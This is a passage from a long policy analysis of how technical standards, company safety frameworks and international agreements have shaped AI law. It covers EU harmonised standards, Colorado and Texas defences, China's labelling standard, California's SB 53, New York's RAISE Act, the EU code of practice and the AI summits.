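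Drafts that pass the enquiry may now skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that when a draft skips the vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore acquire legal force before the committee has answered objections to it. EN 18286 seems to have had a final vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records that a vote closed on 11 June 2026.

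### Did late standards give industry its delay?

The European Parliament and Council officially justified the new dates by saying that standards had arrived late and national authorities had been appointed late, which together threatened to make compliance much more expensive. Companies had been using the same argument. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and in October LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) connected the delayed standards with calls to suspend the high-risk duties. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reported that banks were pleased with the result.

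It is harder to show that companies caused the delay. The closest thing to evidence is the long argument over ISO/IEC 42001, but the American companies involved wanted Europe to accept a text that ISO had already finished. If they had won, at least one standard would have been ready far sooner, so they do not seem to have been stalling. Companies that sell in Europe also have an interest in getting standards on time, because the presumption of conformity mainly benefits them.

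There are less sinister explanations. The Commission allowed less than two years for the first set of standards, although ISO usually expects a single standard to take three years. The Commission made its request 14 months before the final text of the Act was published, so the committee was drafting standards for a law that could still change. Its members also had to write about discrimination and other fundamental rights, which product-safety committees had rarely done. Governments were also late in appointing their own authorities, which company experts in JTC 21 can't have caused.

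The Commission was cutting back regulation in many fields in 2025 and might well have eased the AI Act even if the standards had been ready. Parts of the omnibus are unrelated to standards. For example, it weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. It also went beyond industry's wishes by banning systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

CMS defended the postponement by arguing that compliance must be technically and institutionally feasible. That is a fair argument for a small provider that can't afford to misread Article 10. Still, the Act allows providers to comply without harmonised standards, and the Commission could have issued common specifications. Legislators chose to postpone the law because the standards weren't ready. The available evidence suggests that companies took advantage of the delay but did not deliberately cause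 it. The outcome is close to displacement, although it is unusual because the absence of voluntary standards held up the law.

### Defences in American state law

American states have instead offered companies safe harbours or affirmative defences. Under a safe harbour, a company that stays within stated limits does not break the law. An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability for an apparent violation if it proves certain facts. This leaves the burden of proof with the company, whereas Europe's presumption puts it on the authority.

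Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained such a defence for developers and users of high-risk systems. To use it, a company had to have found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with ISO/IEC 42001, or with a framework at least as strict. So a certificate alone would not have protected the maker of the ranking software if it had never noticed that the software disadvantaged women. The governor signed the law with reservations, and in 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it. The 2024 text therefore shows how legislators can use a standard, but it is a less reliable guide to the protection a Colorado company has now.

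Texas passed a narrower law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly forbids intentional misuse, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A company isn't liable if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It also isn't liable if it discovers the violation through testing or a complaint, and there the statute doesn't mention a framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Following NIST's profile therefore adds little protection, since a company has several other ways to avoid liability.

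NIST wrote its framework as flexible advice. The framework describes how to organise the work of finding, measuring and managing risks but sets no threshold for compliance, and it is not obvious how a court would decide whether a company had complied. Both states referred to the latest version of a NIST document, which lets an agency change what the defence requires without a vote in the state legislature. Europe avoids this problem by citing a dated edition. If JTC 21 revises EN 18286:2026, the new text carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and published it.

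### Contracts with public buyers

A government can also make a standard binding on its suppliers without passing a law. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication, and in November 2025 it began phasing in certification. A contractor that lies about its compliance can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

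A ministry buying the ranking software could likewise demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its next tender. This is quick, but it binds only those who want the contract, and purchasing officers may favour a certificate because it is easy to check, even when it shows little about the product. Purchasing rules can also lead to wider law. A European standard on accessible technology began in 2014 as a tool for public buyers, and the EU later gave public-sector websites and apps that met it a presumption of conformity with the EU law governing them.

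### China's mandatory labelling standard

China made its standard for labelling AI-generated content compulsory from the start, without waiting for companies to adopt it voluntarily. Four government agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025, and the rules and their technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September that year. The code "GB" marks a compulsory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one.

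The standard requires the text of a visible label on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, so a picture of 1,000 by 800 pixels needs letters at least 40 pixels high. A video must show its label for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies who generated the file.

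China introduced the duty and the technical detail together, so companies there could not argue that the law should wait for a standard. The EU's rule on marking synthetic content did not specify a format, and the omnibus gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. China's approach leaves less room for better methods, since a company with a superior watermark must still apply the prescribed label.

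Kerry found that companies do most of the drafting of Chinese standards, so officials do not necessarily write all of a compulsory one. The labelling standard was mandatory from its first day, but the national cybersecurity standards committee had published a voluntary guide to labelling in August 2023, which gave Chinese companies two years to get used to the idea.

### Trade rules that favour international standards

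The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade aims to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on a relevant international standard if one exists. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim and follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can rebut that presumption.

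Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard allowed other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Hennessy and Mügge describe the agreement as firmly establishing that international standards come first, but Article 2.4 lets a government depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its legitimate aim. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting job applicants because it was designed to protect organisations. Under the sardines ruling, the country that complained would have to prove that the standard is appropriate.

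Other limits make a successful complaint against the AI Act even less likely. Article 2.4 applies to compulsory regulations, while harmonised standards are formally voluntary and come under a softer code of practice. The agreement covers goods but not services. A robot with built-in AI is clearly a good, but ranking software that an employer uses through a web browser may well be a service. Only governments can bring cases. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear appeals, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing.

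In a 2012 dispute over labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's judges held that an international standard must come from a body open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. They rejected a standard from a group that new countries could join only by invitation. A text from the Frontier Model Forum or SAFA would almost certainly fail that test, regardless of how many countries its members sold to. Companies therefore have a reason to take their texts to ISO, where the same words could count as an international standard. In practice, the trade rule probably matters more as an argument during drafting than as a threat of litigation.

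### The objection to private drafting

Critics of the European system object that private committees are writing rules about fundamental rights. Voters can't remove the members of JTC 21, whose discussions are mostly confidential, and the public has to buy the standards. The objection is more serious for the AI Act than for most product laws, because engineers can test how much weight a ladder bears, but how much discrimination a hiring system may produce is a political question.

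The EU's Court of Justice has answered part of this criticism. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it could interpret them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy safety standards, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such texts. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once the Official Journal has cited them. However, dealers still sell them, and people have to request disclosure from an institution, whereas other laws are freely published online.

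The European Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation and that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The same goes for minutes and experts' contributions. The public can therefore obtain the finished rule but not the record of who asked for which wording. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman called the lack of access to JTC 21's agendas and minutes an unresolved problem.

Court review is limited too. An applicant who believed a standard tolerated too much bias would struggle to challenge it directly, because EU law makes it hard for individuals to contest general measures. She would usually sue in a national court instead, which could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling. That takes years, and she would first have to find out that the software had ranked her unfairly.

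Defenders reply that the committee's text gains no legal force without public approval. The Commission reviews it, elected governments and the Parliament can object, and anyone can comment during the enquiry. The consumer organisation ANEC also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission's review was meaningful.

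This is a good answer where the Act is clear. If a draft standard left out logging, an official could compare it with Article 12 and send it back. The answer is weaker where the Act is vague. The Act gives no figure for acceptable bias, for example, so an official has nothing to compare a standard's limit with. The Commission could press the committee for a stricter limit, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference may damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which rests on independent experts reaching consensus. Legislators could avoid this dilemma by setting the limit themselves and letting the committee work out how to measure bias.

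## From company safety frameworks to statutes

When the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, the legal duty already exists and the standard supplies the detail. Company safety frameworks, by contrast, came before the American laws that require them. Developers wrote the first ones, governments persuaded more developers to promise them, and two states then made them compulsory. They are the best candidate for a case of codification in AI law, and because most of the drafts are public, readers can check which promises became duties.

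### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. If tests showed that a model had reached the next level, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards or pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. It rated models from low to critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk as medium or lower with safeguards in place.

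The evaluator now called METR helped to develop the idea behind the companies' frameworks, and in 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the government published alongside that request, recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. The document came out five weeks after Anthropic's policy and probably borrowed from it, but OpenAI's framework came after the request, so industry practice was already partly a response to a government in 2023.

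### The promises made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Meta, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. The UK government later added more companies to the list.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold. The other commitments were softer. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, including in the sentence on outside evaluations, and the text did not require companies to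 report incidents to anyone.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, the report noted, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into legal requirements. Three of the resulting texts can be compared with what companies promised: the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

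### Four duties in five texts

| Text | Publish a framework | Set capability thresholds | Report serious incidents | Use outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from September 2023 | The company's own choice | Levels defined by the company, with safeguards for each | No duty to tell an authority | Some outside audits, on the company's terms |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish by February 2025 | "Intolerable" risk levels; no release if safeguards fall short | None | Consider outside results "as appropriate" |
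| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Full copy to the EU's AI Office; public summary if necessary | Measurable tiers; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Publish it and comply with it | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Describe their use; report how far they were involved |
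| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As in California |

The next table shows how long after Anthropic's first policy each later text was published or signed, and compares each text with the promises or drafts that came before it.

| Text | Date | Lag | Strengthened | Dropped |
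|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 8 months | Sixteen companies made the same promise | Common definitions of risk levels |
| EU code | 10 July 2025 | 22 months | Outside evaluation, incident reports, a regulator's access | Publication of the full framework |
| SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 24 months | Penalties, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The promise not to release a model |
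| RAISE Act as amended | 27 March 2026 | 30 months | Faster incident reports, power to make further rules | The bill's own ban on risky releases, most of its penalties |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 27 months after Anthropic's policy. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, 39 months after the policy.

These lags make the companies' lead look larger than it was, because legislators had proposed some of the duties much earlier. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, less than five months after Anthropic's policy and three months before the Seoul commitments. The bill would have required a written safety protocol and incident reports. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed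 it in September 2024. Companies were still first with frameworks and thresholds, but legislators proposed requiring incident reports before the Seoul commitments were made.

### What California took from the companies

SB 53 explicitly builds on the companies' own practice. In the full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily writing and publishing safety frameworks, and that this had become "an industry best practice". It added that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so reporting had to be mandatory. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, which can be part of a "system card or model card", the industry's own terms for the documents it already published with new models.

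The thresholds in California's SB 53 did not come from the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, while SB 53 sets the bar at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A definition supplied by the companies would probably have been much harder to meet. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure that President Biden had used in an October 2023 executive order. Anthropic later used California's figures in its draft federal bill of October 2026.

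Advocacy groups and experts also shaped the bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the bill to a working group of experts that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The experts had studied company practice, so their report could have brought the industry's ideas into the bill without any company asking for it.

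SB 53 requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write their own safety frameworks and comply with them, but it sets no safety threshold itself. The maximum penalty for breaking a framework is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

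Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons. Releasing such a model would break California law, even though the state never wrote that rule. But the developer could delete the rule first and then release the model without violating its framework, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

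### Incidents that need no report

New York sets shorter deadlines for incident reports than California, but the definitions of a reportable incident matter just as much. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt. The EU code would give the developer five days to report the theft, because it expressly counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's bill of June 2025 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

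California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's amended RAISE Act copies that definition but gives developers less time to report. Under these rules, either state might not learn of a theft until someone had used the stolen model to hurt people.

### How one clause brings in future industry texts

The first item a Californian framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must explain its approach and then comply with that explanation, but the clause itself does not require it to follow any of these standards or practices.

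If SAFA, the planned standards body, recommended ten days of outside testing for cyber skills before every release, a developer that wrote the ten days into its framework would make them binding on itself and could pay a penalty for stopping after six. A developer that instead explained that it considers the recommendation unnecessary would probably have met the duty. Ignoring a widely accepted recommendation would be riskier, because the attorney general could argue that the framework is incomplete.

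Industry bodies thus gain some influence over the law without another vote in the legislature. SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus", so it is unclear whether an agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's six members would count or whether open-model developers would also have to agree. Depending on how strict it is, an agreement would either put pressure on companies with weaker practices or give them something respectable to cite.

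International standards are harder to use here. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares them with the companies' frameworks to identify similarities, gaps and conflicts. An obvious gap is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets no danger threshold.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of California's own rules, if the state's Office of Emergency Services finds it at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the federal document violates SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose it.

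The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines a "best practice" as one accepted among providers of the most advanced models. But it often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Providers therefore can't always lower the requirement by agreeing to do less. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

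### New York's successive drafts

New York's RAISE Act provides a better record than California's law of what legislators wanted and what they gave up. The New York State Senate publishes the text that legislators introduced in March 2025, the version they passed in June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026).

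| Provision | March 2025 | June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
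| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |
| Regulator can add requirements | No | No | Yes |

For a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing to train its frontier models, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million in March 2025 to $10 million in June and $1 million in the final law.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendments removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower section. But the June 2025 text already lacked both, so legislators had removed them before Governor Kathy Hochul began to negotiate. The ban on risky releases and most of the penalties were removed later.

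Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the technology industry lobbied against the bill during this period and that Hochul first proposed rewriting almost all of it on California's model. Legislators resisted and kept the 72-hour deadline and a dedicated office to administer the law.

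Much of New York's final text is California's with a few words changed, including the finding about voluntary frameworks. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California asks how they "approach" it. The shared wording is much clearer evidence of copying than anything linking either statute to Seoul. It also suggests that an industry practice can spread from state to state after only one legislature adopts it, since the next may copy the statute.

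### Europe wrote the duties first

European lawmakers proposed legal duties before companies made most of their safety commitments. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its safety policy, the European Parliament voted to require developers of large models to assess and reduce risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct for these models instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that kept binding duties and added a code to explain them.

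The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, eleven months before the code was ready. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties the Act places on providers of the most advanced models: evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify how to evaluate a model or when a risk is too high. Those details are in the code's safety chapter.

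The drafters seem to have taken the answers from the companies' frameworks. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These closely match the four categories in OpenAI's framework of December 2023. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, before the code came out, so the code requires an assessment that the company had dropped from its own framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework about ten weeks after the code came out.

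The code is stricter than the American laws when a model's test results are bad. A signatory can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as the company's own staff, test the model. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. It must also give some outside researchers free access after release, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

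Companies had safety frameworks before the law existed, and they now have a reason to rewrite them to fit the code. METR (2025) published a template for these frameworks that marks which passages derive from particular measures in the code.

### Who wrote the code

Independent experts chaired the drafting, which began in September 2024 and took about nine months. Nearly a thousand people took part, and according to the chairs' statement, providers, civil society and independent experts gave several rounds of feedback. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the researcher Markus Anderljung, who led a 2023 paper on frontier regulation with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Expert networks like this one may also explain similar wording in company and government texts, since some of the same people helped write both.

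In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the process favoured the companies. Providers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could only send written comments and vote on questions online. The European Commission could reply that the providers would have to apply the code. Still, when the final version appeared, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen seemed unconcerned about appearing close to them. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said (quoted in ASIS International, 2025).

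Access does not prove influence, so the drafts are again more informative. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders fixed measures of compliance. It had 16 commitments for the most advanced models and the final chapter has 10, but those totals exaggerate the cut because the drafters merged some commitments and moved outside evaluation to an appendix. Whistleblower protection did become weaker, going from a separate commitment to an item in a list of examples of a healthy risk culture.

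If the companies had controlled the drafting, they probably would not have required themselves to use outside evaluators. They may have been able to make the code vaguer and shorter but not to remove its main requirements, which rested on a law that already applied to them.

### Signing, refusing and enforcement

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that it could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leading Chinese developers did not sign, and neither did Meta, although it had made the Seoul commitments fourteen months earlier.

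Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the code, so the code remains a reference point even for companies that rejected it.

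The code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing has less legal effect than some accounts suggest. CSET, for example, writes that signing brings a presumption of conformity. The benefit is practical, since a signatory knows what the Commission will look for and can expect fewer questions.

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, examine models, order recalls and impose fines on the same scale as for high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of that, or €600 million, which is several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

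Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the code. The Commission took nearly two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A slow start would therefore be weak evidence of whether the AI Office intends to use its powers.

### What companies wanted from the states

Trade associations opposed the bills in both states. One of them, the Software & Information Industry Association, told Stateline that California's bill, SB 53, was "overly prescriptive and burdensome". Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

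In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This has some merit because the code is stricter than SB 53 on several points, and developers would have less paperwork. But signatories send their full frameworks to EU regulators and can publish only a summary. Californians would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to enforce a code that companies had joined voluntarily and could leave.

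The final law gives OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. California accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own, only for incident reports, and only if they are at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed the provision as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. The partial concession after OpenAI's request suggests that the company had some influence, though other companies also wanted federal rules to come first.

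Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could burden smaller companies. After Governor Hochul and legislators agreed on a text in December, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, while repeating that they preferred a federal law. The agreed text was close to California's SB 53, which would bind both companies from 1 January 2026 anyway.

### Were these laws simply cheap to pass?

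A sceptic could accept every textual similarity and still deny that the companies shaped the law. On this view, legislators wanted to pass something after SB 1047 failed, and they chose duties that the largest developers were already carrying out because those would meet the least resistance. The frameworks would have been merely convenient, and any other undemanding practice would have served as well.

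Newsom's conduct supports part of this. When he vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models and that small ones could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to Stateline. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so that objection can't have been decisive. The bills differed in the burden they put on developers, since SB 53 had no audits and no ban on dangerous releases. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented it as a law that would boost innovation as well as protect the public.

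The missing ban on releasing unsafe models is even stronger evidence that legislators weren't simply copying the industry's text. At Seoul, the companies had promised not to release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds, and legislators copying the text would have included that promise. New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025, but it was removed during negotiations, while the industry was lobbying against the bill. Nothing public shows which company, if any, asked for its removal. Legislators kept the parts of the voluntary texts that require a company to describe what it does, but dropped the part that could have prevented a product's release.

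Incident reporting is a weak counterexample. The Seoul commitments did not include it and all three later texts do, but the two states define an incident so narrowly that a developer may go for years without having to file a report, so the duty puts little burden on companies. Whistleblower protection is a better counterexample. California included it although no clause at Seoul required it, and it can cost a company a good deal in court.

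The companies' frameworks probably gave the laws their structure, while the political difficulty of opposing the industry limited what legislators put into them. A legislature that only wanted an easy bill could have required a register of models, a yearly letter from the chief executive or a warning label. California instead required a framework with thresholds, safeguards for each threshold and a review before release, which is the structure Anthropic published in 2023.

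On 15 May 2026, Andrew Gounardes (2026), the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York State Senate, introduced a more demanding bill, under which the state would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. Regulators would have to consider industry best practices and international standards, but could set stricter requirements than either. A developer could then no longer meet its duty by accurately describing a weak framework.

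## Summits, codes and treaties between governments

California turned company safety frameworks into law with a vote in its legislature and the governor's signature. Governments that want one rule to apply in several countries need a treaty, which each country must sign and ratify, usually with its parliament's approval. Treaties normally bind countries, not companies, so each country also needs a domestic law requiring its developers to comply. Almost none of the agreements governments have made about AI since 2023 are treaties.

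### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other hosts have continued the series.

| Summit | What companies offered | What governments signed | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A role for governments in testing models before release | Declaration recognising the risks of frontier AI | Both signed |
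| Seoul, May 2024 | Published safety frameworks | Ministerial statement promising shared risk thresholds | Only the US signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Frameworks promised at Seoul | Declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI | Only China signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Both signed |

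None of these texts is enforceable. The Seoul summit came closest to a common rule. The companies' promise there let each developer decide which risks were intolerable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that a day later, 27 governments and the EU agreed to identify thresholds for such risks together. According to TVC News, governments and companies expected to settle these "red lines" at the next summit, in Paris.

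In Paris, by contrast, the French hosts concentrated on investment, and participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations of companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city (RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*). Fifty-eight countries backed the final declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain refused to sign because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*).

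By then the companies had produced some frameworks, but the governments had produced no thresholds. Nothing suggests that developers as a group wanted the subject dropped, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", though a company content to keep setting its own thresholds had no reason to complain in public.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was organised around seven themes called chakras. CeSIA, a French group that campaigns for AI safety, titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The companies' promises were also milder than at Seoul. They included publishing aggregate figures on how people use a chatbot, which is useful to economists but will never delay a product. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations,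 neither of which limited what a developer could release.

### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and that October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks before release, reporting a model's limitations and protecting its weights from theft.

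The G7 code is probably the best example of a corporate pledge turning into an international text. When seven American companies made their pledges to the White House in July 2023, the White House said the pledges would support Japan's work in the G7. Both the pledges and the code cover testing and security, as almost any such text would. But the companies also promised to use their most advanced systems on society's greatest challenges, and the code calls on developers to give priority to the world's greatest challenges. That clause isn't necessary in a safety code, so the drafters most likely borrowed it from the pledges. American officials negotiated the pledges and then took part in the G7 talks, so any influence the companies had on the code passed through a government.

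In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme based on the code. A company answers a long questionnaire about how it finds and manages risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The first round drew 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. That is fewer than signed the EU's code of practice, although the EU's code demands far more. The EU's code probably attracted more participants because signing it makes it easier to show compliance with a law, while a company that ignores the OECD's questionnaire loses nothing.

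The scheme's main merit is that every company answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare the answers. A government could make answering compulsory and punish false answers, which would be much quicker than writing a new form. The G7 has shown little interest in going further. Its members updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Evian a month later didn't mention the process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

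### The network of government testers

Most of the government institutes that test advanced models belong to a network that began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British and American institutes had dropped "Safety" from their own names earlier that year.

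The network's new name describes its work fairly well. Members test the same models in different languages or on the same tasks, compare their results and try to find out why they differ. Without shared methods, the same model could pass a test in one country and fail it in another, so a treaty that set a threshold would need something like the network's work before it could function.

Companies provide their models for testing voluntarily. According to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the Bletchley and Seoul meetings secured commitments from large developers to test their systems with the institutes. CAISI, the American member, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. If an institute finds something alarming, it can warn the developer and its own government, but the network has no power to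 stop a release.

The American part of this arrangement has become less certain. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new channel would connect with CAISI's testing or run alongside it. If the United States classified its tests, other members of the network would learn little from them.

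### A binding treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The parties must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain, and make sure that the systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

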